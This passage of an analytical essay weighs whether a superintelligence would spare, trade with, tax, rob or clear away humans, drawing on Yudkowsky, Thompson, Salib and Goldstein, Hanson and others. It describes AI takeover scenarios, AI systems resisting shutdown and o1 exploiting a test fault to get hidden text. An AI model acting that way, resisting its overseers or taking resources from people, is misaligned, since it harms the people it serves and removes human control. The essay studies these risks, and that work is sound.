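A more general argument comes from ecology. Its supporters say that most relationships between unequal species with different aims end in mutualism, avoidance or indifference. They are responding to the fable that opens Bostrom's 2014 book, where sparrows plan to raise an owl as their servant and the implied danger is that it might turn on them.

Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves, in turn, find it easier to catch rodents near the monkeys. People could wipe out bees but benefit from their pollination. A swimmer who meets a jellyfish usually swims around it, since that takes less effort than trying to wipe out all jellyfish, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton.

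The second part of the argument is that greater ability wouldn't change the pattern. A cleverer machine would find it easier to destroy us, but also easier to avoid us, cooperate with us or get its materials elsewhere. Knowing its ability therefore isn't enough to predict which it would choose.

That is correct, but avoiding someone also means giving up whatever you could have done with the space they occupy. A more capable machine might be giving up more, because it would find more uses for the same land and sunlight. People lived beside many forests for thousands of years before they had the tools and the reasons to clear them.

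Counting relationships also makes the conclusion look stronger than it is. Most pairs of species hardly meet, so in most of the cases counted nothing was at stake, and a survey of current relationships leaves out species that have died out. Supporters of the argument accept that indifference has been ruinous for many rainforest species. Mutualism can also turn into something like farming, which may be comfortable for the animals but does not leave them alone.

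A balance between species need not be gentle, either. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an experiment from the late 1970s in which Michael Wade and his colleagues bred groups of beetles for slow population growth. The population came into balance, but it did so because some beetles laid fewer eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some ate larvae. One might have hoped that the beetles would eat less instead.

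### The sunlight argument

The best-known reply to the hope that machines would leave us alone is Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. It disputes a claim common among people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would have no use for the Earth. Yudkowsky considers a machine that builds a Dyson shell, a structure of collectors surrounding the Sun, and would have to leave a gap in it for sunlight to reach the Earth.

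We can work out the size of the gap from two distances. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with area πR², where R is the Earth's radius. By the time sunlight reaches us, it has spread over a sphere with area 4πd², where d is our distance from the Sun. The Earth's share of the light is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

The Earth's radius R is about 6.4 million metres, and its distance d from the Sun is about 150 billion metres. The share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is (R / 2d)², or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. In Yudkowsky's example, the French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault has a fortune of $170 billion, and the same share of it is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but that doesn't mean he will.

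Schmidhuber says there is a billion times more sunlight in space than on Earth, and concludes that machines will look elsewhere. Yudkowsky answers that a machine collecting all the sunlight elsewhere would still get slightly more by collecting Earth's as well.

People leave pennies on the pavement because picking one up is worth less to them than the effort of bending down. But covering the Earth's slice of the sky would take a machine about as much effort as covering any other slice of that size. If the other slices were worth the effort, so is ours, unless people could make covering it much harder.

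Critics have pointed out that the real Arnault has given away a lot of money. Yudkowsky replies that this is beside the point, because Arnault gives to causes he cares about. Someone with his fortune who handed out $77 at random would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more than two billion things to spend it on. A better objection is that we already have the sunlight and would be asking the machine not to take it, like the founder of a tiny firm who asks the new owner for a small pension. Most people would find that request compelling, but they would do so because they give some weight to the founder's welfare. An indifferent machine would treat taking $77 and declining to give it as the same.

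Keeping human bodies alive would take even less energy. A person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight falling on the Earth, or about a thirtieth of a cent on Arnault's scale. Feeding people would take more sunlight than this, because plants capture only a small part of the light they receive. Yudkowsky uses the figure to argue that the size of the solar system makes no difference to whether a machine would spare us. A machine that wanted us alive could do it with a fraction of the light the Earth gets now, and having more light elsewhere wouldn't give a machine a reason to spare us if it didn't already have one.

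Yudkowsky's argument proves that a machine wouldn't have a reason to spare us just because it would give up very little sunlight by doing so. It doesn't prove that the machine would have no other reason, and he doesn't claim that it does. Even a very small concern for humans could be enough. He separately denies that we could count on trading for our sunlight. Some people suggest that a machine might keep the biosphere for its scientific interest, or behave well in case it one day has to bargain with another civilisation. Either reason would have to outweigh what the machine could do with the light, for as long as it wanted the light.

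### Would any machine want all of it?

The sunlight argument assumes that at least one machine would want all the energy it could get. A machine satisfied with a few gigawatts wouldn't build the shell. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect one that would want more.

One objection is that companies would, for commercial reasons, keep building AIs until they got one that didn't go its own way. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or someone else would continue.

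He also argues that training a machine to solve hard problems makes it tenacious. His example is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI was testing whether it could break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found an opening that OpenAI had left by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text. He compares this with the chess engine Stockfish, which tries to keep every pawn, though it has no emotions. You could build a version that gave up a pawn when it was sure of winning, but that would be more complicated.

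Both examples show an AI persisting at a task that has an end. Once o1 had the hidden text, it had done what OpenAI asked, and Stockfish doesn't look for more computers between games. Such persistence would lead to a Dyson shell only if the task were open-ended. Yudkowsky thinks companies will give AIs such tasks, because curing cancer and ageing takes tenacity and going further always brings a little more profit.

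We can't conclude much from the modest ambitions of many clever people, because nobody has ever offered them the universe. Yudkowsky concedes that some people would turn it down.

Designers could try to give the machine modest goals. The obvious method is to set a target, such as a million paperclips, but Bostrom warned in 2014 that this might not be enough. The machine could never be certain that it had made a million, so it might use any spare resources to count them again. An agent that accepts any result above a set level, which economists call satisficing, avoids this problem. If the machine only has to be 95% sure that it has made a million paperclips, it has no reason to keep counting once it is.

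Yudkowsky replies that satisficing is unstable. An agent that seeks only a satisfactory result might find that the easiest way to get it is to build a second agent that works much harder, and its goal doesn't require it to limit that second agent. This could happen, but the goal only permits such a drastic plan and doesn't favour it. Building a new superintelligence is rarely the easiest way to fetch a quart of milk. It might well be the easiest way to cure ageing, so the danger is greatest for the ambitious tasks that companies most want done.

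Some goals fall between a fixed target and an endless appetite because they have diminishing returns. Suppose a machine's satisfaction is E / (E + 1), where E is its power supply in gigawatts. It is half satisfied with one gigawatt and 99% satisfied with 99, and it never reaches 100%. If it already had the rest of the Sun's output, adding the sunlight that reaches the Earth would raise its satisfaction by about one part in 10²⁷. A machine whose satisfaction rose in proportion to its power would gain 4.5 parts in 10 billion from the same sunlight.

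Both gains are positive, so both machines would take our light if doing so had no downside. But the machine with diminishing returns would gain almost nothing from most of the shell, so even a tiny risk or inconvenience would deter it.

Yudkowsky doubts that training would produce anything so tidy. He expects a machine with many strange goals, perhaps a hundred, and thinks a simple goal would have no limits on time, space or effort, because such limits add complexity. One open-ended goal is enough to leave the machine's wants unlimited. If each of a hundred goals had an independent 2% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was would be 87%. But having many goals also makes it more likely that one would favour keeping people alive, so it doesn't clearly make things worse for us.

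A similar calculation applies to a world with several machines. If each of ten machines had a 90% chance of being modest, again independently, all ten would be modest only about 35% of the time. Machines that companies train in similar ways would probably resemble each other, so it's more likely that either all would be modest or none would. The modest ones might also restrain a greedy one. But people who expect every superintelligence to leave us alone need something to keep all of them modest, including those that later machines build. Yudkowsky thinks the only good answer is a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

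### Earth comes first

Machines will start on Earth, where the data centres, power stations, mines and chip factories are, even if they would eventually find most of what they want in space. Schmidhuber's own account of how machines would spread supports this. He tells Tian that no 3D printer can yet make a complete copy of itself, because that takes many other machines to dig up and refine the materials, and a lot of people to manage and repair everything. He expects whole societies of robots to take over these jobs, under strong commercial pressure because the robots' owners would become very rich. The robots would presumably learn to do this where the industry already is.

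Humans know that asteroids contain enormous amounts of metal, but we still mine our metal on Earth. Those who expect machines to leave quickly answer that space is hard for us because we need air, water and food. A machine needs none of these, and lifting a kilogram free of the Earth's gravity takes only about 17 kilowatt-hours of energy, if the launcher wastes none. But a machine that finds space easy would also find it easy to mine the seabed or cover a desert with solar panels. It would choose whichever took less effort, and at first that would probably be whatever was nearest. It could also go to space without giving up anything on Earth.

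The growth of machine industry on Earth could harm us long before any resource ran short. Humans use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines built nuclear plants that produced 1% as much power as that sunlight, they would be producing nearly ninety times what humans use now. All that energy would end up as heat and warm the planet almost as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. An industry that started at humanity's current power use and doubled every year would reach that level in less than seven years. Concern about overheating might then push the machines' industry into space, as Lovelock's argument would suggest, but machines can tolerate much more heat than wheat can, so the warming could damage our crops before the machines had reason to move.

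We would have some protection at first, because the machines would still need people to run the power stations and make the chips. If Schmidhuber is right, they would also be most curious about us then. The danger would be greatest once they no longer needed people but still needed the Earth. A machine might shorten that period if it could send a small self-copying factory to the asteroids early on. But it would leave behind people who knew how to build a superintelligence and might build another that would compete for the same asteroids.

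## The case that trade, law and rivalry would protect us

A machine that still needed the Earth might also have a use for the people on it. Several economists, lawyers and philosophers argue that even a machine indifferent to our welfare could gain more by trading with us than by robbing or killing us. They think law and competition between machines could make trade even more attractive.

### Paying the ants

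People often dismiss this hope by saying that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), who leads AI Impacts, disputes the usual explanation for this, which is that ants have nothing we want, or nothing we couldn't just take. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, carry glue to cracks and look for leaks inside walls. Farmers have used them against pests since about 400 AD. We can't get most of this work by force, which only lets us kill ants and take their dirt and crumbs.

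She estimated roughly what it would cost to have ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms, which costs around $3 if the ants accept sugar. She raised this to $5 in case they wanted more than bare subsistence. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass. If they need three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, they move about 70 grams a day, and she guessed that fewer crumbs than that fall in a small cafeteria. The colony could therefore keep the floor clean for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour.

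According to Grace, we don't hire ants because we can't communicate with them, so we can't tell them what we want or offer them anything in return. They also may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. A machine could talk to us, and though it might have many ideas we couldn't follow, simple deals don't require them. Even an offer like "go over there and we won't kill you" would do ants a lot of good if they could understand it.

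Critics reply that communication is often not enough for trade. People can communicate with dogs but seldom trade with them. They own dogs and breed them to be more useful, and a police dog gets food and praise whatever its work is worth. Beekeepers take honey and leave cheap syrup in its place. Enslaved people could talk to their owners, who still didn't pay them. Grace explains well why nobody hires ants, but that explanation doesn't predict how a much stronger party will treat someone it can both talk to and command.

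A second reply is that humans may eventually have nothing to sell. Grace concedes that the comparison with ants is too favorable to us here, since ants can do many things people can't, while machines may one day do everything people can. She answers that machines could become very powerful long before then, and that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way, though this offer helps only if the machine leaves us somewhere to go. Edge's *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular* predicts that intelligent machines will draw on what humans can contribute, because connected minds achieve more than separate ones, but that our contribution will gradually fade.

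### What comparative advantage guarantees

According to a standard economic argument, we would have something to sell even if machines were better than us at everything. It rests on comparative advantage, the result that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything.

Suppose a machine can either solve 100 engineering problems or inspect 10 bridges in an hour, while a person can solve one problem or inspect one bridge. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to inspect a bridge, it could solve 10 problems, whereas the person could solve only one. If the machine solves five problems for the person in exchange for a bridge inspection, the person ends up four problems better off and the machine five.

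In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein use this reasoning to argue that human work could keep its value for much longer than many people expect. They suggest that machine labour might become so valuable that machines would rather hire people for lesser tasks than spend their own time on them.

But comparative advantage also sets an upper limit on the wage. The machine in the example can inspect a bridge itself in six minutes, so it will never pay more for the job than six minutes of its time is worth. While machines are scarce, that time could be worth a lot. Once anybody can run another copy for a dollar an hour, nobody will pay a person more than ten cents to inspect a bridge. Both sides would still gain from the trade, but the person couldn't live on ten cents an hour.

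Something like this happened to horses. After cars arrived, it was probably still worth hiring a horse to pull a cart at some price, but for most horses that price no longer covered the hay. Yudkowsky points out that the usual arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that all the workers continue to exist. It doesn't show that employing them is worth more than their food or the land they live on. Europeans could have grown richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but some could grow even richer by taking their land.

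Yudkowsky applies the same point to buying our sunlight back from a machine that wanted all of it. We would have to use the light to make something the machine valued more than anything it could make with the same light, and he thinks it would be odd if we could. He compares this to selling Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault would get $77 worth of enjoyment from it, he can buy one for less elsewhere.

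The horse comparison leaves out the important fact that horses owned nothing, while people will start out owning nearly all the land, mines and power stations. A human with no job could live on rent. Whether people could keep this property depends on what a stronger party would gain by taking it.

### Robbing, taxing and paying in advance

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Henry Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, treats this as an old problem about rulers and bandits. Economists have used their methods to explain cooperation among ants and termites, and he expects the same methods to work for superintelligences. He imagines a machine that gives human welfare no weight and wants to make paperclips. It needs zinc to make them, and humans own the zinc. He then worsens the humans' position in stages.

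At first people can still punish the machine, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting it off from the internet. They will do this only if punishing a theft is less bad for them than putting up with it. The machine anticipates their choice, so it buys its zinc if they would punish theft and steals it if they wouldn't. People then tolerate the theft, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would take too many resources.

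Next, Thompson supposes that the machine is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals elsewhere. People can then move their zinc production to a rival's territory. A machine that takes everything will drive away its future supply, so it may settle for a part. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It protects people only if some rival would take less, and he suggests that one might need less zinc or be more benevolent. If all the machines are equally greedy, or if they collude, people gain nothing by moving. Competition between machines could also harm people over time, for example by rewarding the machines that devote the fewest resources to them.

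In the third stage, one machine rules everybody and nobody can leave. Thompson relies on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory has a stake in what the territory produces. A machine that takes everything people have will get a lot once but little afterwards, because they will have little reason to make more zinc. Moderate taxes would bring in revenue for as long as people keep working.

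Let S be what the machine gets the first time it robs people, s what it can take in each later year, and T the yearly tax. If its discount factor is δ, the two policies are worth

Tax: T / (1 − δ)

Rob: S + δs / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging shows that the machine does at least as well by taxing when

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Suppose that robbing people brings in 100 at once and 5 a year afterwards, while taxing them brings in 30 a year. Taxing is worth more to the machine if its discount factor is above 70/95, or about 0.74. With a discount factor of 0.7, the machine values robbery at about 112 and taxation at 100, so it robs. With a discount factor of 0.8, robbery is worth 120 and taxation 150, so it taxes. The same condition applies in the second stage, where T is the part a machine can take each year without driving people to a rival.

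Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers have proposed building AI systems that care only about the near future, hoping this will make them less likely to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted machine is more likely to rob. But a machine's patience also depends on how secure it is. A machine that could live forever still has reason to grab what it can now if it expects a rival to replace it next year.

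In the final stage the machine gets only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many machines have insecure claims to the same zinc. Thompson adapts Peter Leeson's account of how people dealt with bandits in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. People who expect robbery produce only enough to live on, so the machine finds almost nothing worth stealing. It can either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc that they will make later. If ignoring them is worth I and trade is worth E, the machine pays when its discount factor over the short wait is at least I/E, which is 0.8 if I is 40 and E is 50. This works without an organised strike, because nobody has a reason to produce a surplus that the machine could steal.

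A machine that could force people to work might not pay them. Thompson accepts this and counts slavery as a form of the third stage. In Thompson's account, the machine would feed, educate and give medical care to its slaves if that raised their output over the long run, and it would avoid pointless cruelty. This might well keep people alive, but few would accept it as coexistence.

He also considers a self-sufficient machine that wants nothing from us and harms us only as a by-product, for example through pollution. He suggests that we could pay it to pollute less, and that worse pollution would give us more reason to find the money. But a machine that needs nothing from us would have little reason to accept payment, however bad the pollution became for us.

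Thompson concludes that the worst outcome would occur only if people can't credibly punish the machine, they can't get away from it, and it is too impatient to care about what they will produce later. He therefore thinks the common view that a powerful and misaligned machine would inevitably destroy us is incomplete.

### Clearing us away

The machine in Thompson's model can trade with people, rob them, take a share of what they make or ignore them. It can't remove them and take their land, energy and materials. Most people who expect extinction worry about that possibility, so it is worth adding to Thompson's model.

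Suppose that clearing people away costs the machine 200 now and brings in 60 a year from next year on. This is worth

60δ / (1 − δ) − 200

The three policies now compare as follows.

| Discount factor | Rob | Tax | Clear people away | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 112 | 100 | −60 | Rob |
| 0.8 | 120 | 150 | 40 | Tax |
| 0.9 | 145 | 300 | 340 | Clear people away |

The machine taxes people only if its discount factor is between about 0.74 and 0.88. If it could also seize the 100 while clearing people away, the upper limit would fall to about 0.81.

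These numbers are invented, but the general pattern doesn't depend on them. A sufficiently patient machine will accept any one-time loss in exchange for a permanently higher income. Patience therefore protects us only while the machine has no better use for what we occupy. Once clearing people away is possible and profitable, a very patient machine is more dangerous than a moderately patient one, although Thompson counts impatience among the conditions for the worst outcome.

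Thompson does give a reason why it might not be profitable. He says a superintelligence could have better uses for its computing power than making zinc, so it might be cheaper to let humans do it. This is the comparative advantage argument again, and it is most convincing while machine labour is scarce. If the machine can build simple equipment that makes more zinc than people can from the same land, it doesn't need to use its own computing power on the work or keep people to do it.

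People could also try to make it less rewarding for machines to clear them away. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy valuable resources if machines took over. Its name comes from a Russian system for launching nuclear weapons after the country's leaders had died. In the example, permanently destroying half of what the machine hoped to use would cut its income from clearing people away to 30 a year, and it would then always do better to tax them. But people might set the system off by accident, or a superintelligence might disable it first.

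### Legal rights for machines

Salib and Goldstein focus mainly on an earlier period, when machines are about as capable as people and neither side can be sure of winning a fight. Under present law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by only 40%, the company has reason to switch it off and build one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system then has instrumental reasons to resist, as Bostrom described. Its resistance gives people a stronger reason to shut it down, which in turn gives it a stronger reason to resist.

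They illustrate this conflict with example payoffs. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. If they leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Threatening the AI system with punishment wouldn't change much, because it already expects its owners to shut it down. People could instead give it a right not to be shut down, which in effect transfers some of the gains from exploiting it back to the system. Suppose that people who exploit a system that doesn't fight back get 5,000 and the system gets nothing. If the law moves 1,500 to the system, the system has more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.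 But if people started with 3,999, no transfer would satisfy both sides, because the system would need at least 1,000 and that would leave people with less than 3,000. People would also be constantly tempted to withdraw the right, because honouring it leaves them with less.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose a different set of rights. AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue anybody who damaged them, as companies already can. A court could enforce a contract in which a system designs a vaccine in exchange for computing power. It couldn't enforce a contract between humans and AI systems not to attack each other, because no court would be left after a successful attack. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, both sides have more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades, which is more than either could gain by attacking. An AI system that owned property would also have something to lose,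 so fines might deter it.

This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but for some discount factors no number of deals would be enough. If δ is now the discount factor from one deal to the next, an endless series of deals worth 3 each has a present value of 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With a thousand deals a year, this is quite easy to meet, since it corresponds to a yearly discount factor of about 0.55. With one deal a week, the yearly factor would have to be about 0.97.

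Peace would also depend on trust. Salib and Goldstein write that cooperation could become the dominant strategy, meaning the best one whatever the other side does, but their own payoffs don't quite support this. If one side attacks, the other gets nothing by continuing to trade and 1,000 by attacking too. Each side therefore does best by matching what it expects the other to do. The rights would make a stable peace possible, which it wasn't before, but each side would still need a reason to believe that the other had chosen it.

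They support their proposal with research on trade and conflict between humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. The people in all this research were about equally capable, so it is more relevant to the period of rough equality than to a world with a superintelligence.

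The proposal also depends on humans remaining useful to the machines. If both sides knew which deal would be the last one worth making, each would have a reason to attack just before it. Expecting that, each would have a reason to attack before the previous deal, and so on back to the first. Salib and Goldstein assume that trade has no known end, and they admit that their scheme fails if people run out of things to offer. Machines might buy our land and minerals, but only until they had all they wanted. After that, trade would continue only if human labour were still worth paying for.

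AI systems might also use their earnings to become powerful enough to stop needing the law. Salib and Goldstein think that where the rights made any difference, they would be more likely to reduce this danger than increase it. That is plausible while machines still need human customers and courts, but it is much less clear what would keep a superintelligence within the law once it no longer needed them.

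### Law instead of shared values

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued that we should worry less about whether machines share our values and more about whether they live under good laws. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought that a powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster. Hanson points out that we already get on with foreigners whose values differ from ours. He thinks trade, contracts and treaties require little more than that people understand each other's offers and predict each other's behaviour. Someone choosing a country to retire to would care more about low prices and freedom from theft than about how its people answered a survey on values.

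Hanson agrees that most horses couldn't earn enough to live on after cars arrived. But people can save, and most now earn far more than they need to survive. Because investments have long paid good returns, he thinks modest savings could support many descendants if their property is secure. A small share of an enormously larger economy might be plenty for everyone. Richer machines could outbid people for things in limited supply, such as Hanson's example of houses with a sea view. Losing out on farmland or energy would be more serious.

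He recommends that people and machines live mixed together and use the same institutions, to keep human property secure. Some alliances would then include both. If machines relied on shared courts for protection from each other, a machine that robbed humans would weaken a system it needed. This might give even an indifferent superintelligence a reason to respect our savings long after our work had lost its value, as long as it had rivals strong enough to threaten it.

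Laws can protect most people's property while leaving out a particular group. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which imprisoned merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism and confiscated everything they owned. Foreign merchants couldn't recover their loans to the prisoners, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. The example gives Hanson some support, since attacking one group's property damaged trade for others, but that damage didn't stop the Inquisition.

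Machines might find it easier to exclude us. A foreign merchant couldn't be sure which of his Portuguese partners the Inquisition would accuse next, but machines could easily tell humans from machines, so they could agree to take human property without making any machine feel less safe. Hanson's proposal is strongest if human and machine property are too entangled to separate, for example because humans and machines own shares in the same companies. Machines capable of redesigning the economy might eventually be able to separate them, and would have good reason to if humans still owned a lot.

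Law also does nothing for people who have no property, and many people today have no savings. A machine that cared about humans might help them anyway, but an indifferent one would help only if paid or legally required to. Governments could give everyone a share in the machine economy before wages fell, but they would have to act while people still had the power to insist on it.

### Bargains with absent parties

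Some people hope that a machine would spare us even if nobody on Earth could offer it anything. It might reason that a distant civilisation is fond of humans and would further the machine's goal there if the machine kept humans alive here. The two could never communicate, so each would have to predict what the other would do. Alternatively, the machine might suspect that it was in a simulation run by somebody who wanted to see how it treated weaker creatures. Keeping us alive would use very little of a superintelligence's resources, so a small chance of a reward might be enough. Nate Soares replies that a machine that reasons this way still cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants, and that humans couldn't examine a superintelligence well enough to tell a real commitment from a lie. This seems right about any bargain with us. A distant superintelligence might be better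 at checking promises and have more to offer, but it would also have to want humans alive, and other absent parties might offer more for a different use of the Earth. Nobody knows whether any of these parties exist or what they would want.

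## The case that the machine would care about us and make us better off

Bargaining would matter much less if the machine already wanted people to do well. Some writers expect that it would, because they think either that a superintelligence would work out what is right and do it, or that its makers could build care for people into it. Others argue more cautiously that even badly flawed training might leave a machine with a little concern for us, and that this might be enough.

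### Would a wiser machine be a kinder one?

Intelligent people usually know more and reason better, so one might expect them to reason better about right and wrong. Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century became supporters of Nazi Germany. Exceptions included Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, German Nobel laureates in physics who were enthusiastic Nazis. In a remark that opens *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, Aaronson also complains that anyone who really separates goals from intelligence can't regard education as a way of making people better. But education works on people who already have ordinary human sympathies, and a machine might not have any.

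The philosopher Steve Petersen makes a more careful argument in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). He points out that even "make as many paperclips as possible" is too vague to program. The goal doesn't specify whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that can never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into paperclips. Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

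A machine that corrects its goal needs a standard to correct it by, or the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. But then meeting that standard looks like its real goal, which it hasn't corrected. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, which means making beliefs and aims fit together without treating any of them as untouchable. People seem to do this when they work out what they really want. Scrooge, for example, comes to value good cheer over money, and most readers think he has found a better goal.

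Coherence also has to hold over time. The philosopher Sharon Street describes a woman called Hortense who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she needs to hire thugs to drag her there. A mind that plans well can't fight itself like this and has to treat its later selves as partners. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, later selves and descendants aren't sharply distinct, so Petersen thinks it would treat its descendants as partners too.

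Petersen then applies the same reasoning backwards. The machine continues a project that its designers began, so it should learn its goal by looking at what they wanted, which was paperclips that people could use. Even if the designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her old boss, the machine would see that her goals had grown out of other people's. It would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

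Petersen puts the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He finds each of his claims plausible, but they all have to be true. His summary contains six claims, and if they were independent and each 82% likely, the chance that all six were true would be about 30%. His argument also doesn't help us if the machine's goal is simple enough to program outright, such as making copies of one exactly specified piece of wire, which he accepts is possible.

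The backward step is the weakest. A machine has reason to want its successors to share its goals, because they will then achieve more of what it wants, but this gives it no reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. A baker may hope her daughter will take over the bakery without thinking that she herself should have become a miner like her father. Coherence also doesn't rule out cruelty. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

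### Knowing what is right

Even a machine that knew what was right might not do it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. Dung accepts that such a machine might give the best answers about what it ought to do and write excellent ethics papers. But if it cared only about paperclips, it would have no motive to follow its own advice.

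Some philosophers accept moral internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being motivated to do it. If they are right, and there are objective moral facts that we can know, it seems to follow that a superintelligence would have to be moral. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality leaned towards believing in objective moral facts, and 41% leaned towards internalism.

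Dung replies that internalism concerns what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then killed everybody to make paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but everybody would still be dead.

The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that a system learns to respond to morally important facts in much the same way as it learns to respond to other facts, so it would be difficult to remove one ability without damaging the other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. Dung answers that this concerns moral ability, not moral motivation. He adds that programmers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, including one that makes a game-playing program go round in circles collecting points. But Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real-world tasks whatever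 its reward. Railton may therefore be right about the machines people are likely to build, even if an immoral superintelligence is possible.

A machine that followed the moral truth might still not favour humans. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), and an impartial judge might hold that against us. Dung says in a footnote that a moral superintelligence might cause our extinction if that were morally good, and that we probably ought not to resist in that case. Some people would accept that outcome. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts those who think the future should stay recognisably human with those who, like Faggella, hope for a "worthy successor" to humanity.

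*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) lists eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold. Van Belle has high confidence that it would put its own needs above ours, but low confidence that beings with greater sentience are more moral or that it would give its creators special treatment. He admits that no empirical evidence supports the list, so his confidence levels are only starting points for discussion.

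Forethought also doubts that even humans with superintelligent advisers would agree about morality. People with very different values now agree that health and wealth are important, but those things are useful for almost any purpose. Two people who start walking from the same place will still be close together after ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. If people who reason without mistakes can end up so far apart, we have little reason to expect a machine with a different starting point to end up where we would want.

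### Building the care in

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks we should try to give machines something like maternal instincts. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother controlled by her baby. He thinks attempts to keep a superintelligence submissive will fail because it will find ways around them. But a machine that cared for us like a mother wouldn't want to remove its own maternal instinct, because it wouldn't want us to die.

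Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent tends to preserve its goals. By that argument, a machine that cared about us would try to keep caring about us. The difficulty is getting it to care in the first place, and Hinton said he didn't know how to do that.

At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and a baby has very little agency. It can make its mother get up at night, but it can't decide what to eat or where to live. Yann LeCun said that Hinton's idea was a simpler version of his own proposal, which is to build machines that can act only to complete objectives people give them, within fixed limits such as not running people over. But fixed limits cover only the harms that somebody thought of in advance, and a caring machine might avoid others too.

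A mother's care is also narrower than Hinton's comparison suggests. She usually reserves it for her own children, and she may harm others to protect them. Some animals abandon or eat their young when food is short. A machine would therefore need a broader instinct than any mother has needed, one that covered all of humanity and lasted when resources were scarce.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, wants machines to care about all sentient life. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that this might be easier than making them care about humans alone, because the machines would be sentient themselves. He thinks people feel for animals because the brain uses the same circuits to model others as it uses to model itself. A machine might do the same, since that is an efficient way to understand others. This is a guess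 about how machines would model other minds, and someone who understands what others feel can use that understanding to hurt them as well as to help them.

Patel objected that most sentient beings may eventually be AIs. If there were 8 trillion digital minds and 8 billion people, people would make up 0.1% of the total. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best aim, but he still thought it had merit.

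What happens to us then depends on how the machine weighs its concern for different beings. If it gave every group a share of its resources in proportion to its numbers, a 0.1% share would give humans far more than we have ever had. But a machine that cared about every sentient being equally might still give us nothing and choose to replace us if it spent its resources wherever they produced the most happiness, because it could probably run many happy digital minds on the energy one human needs.

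### How little concern would be enough?

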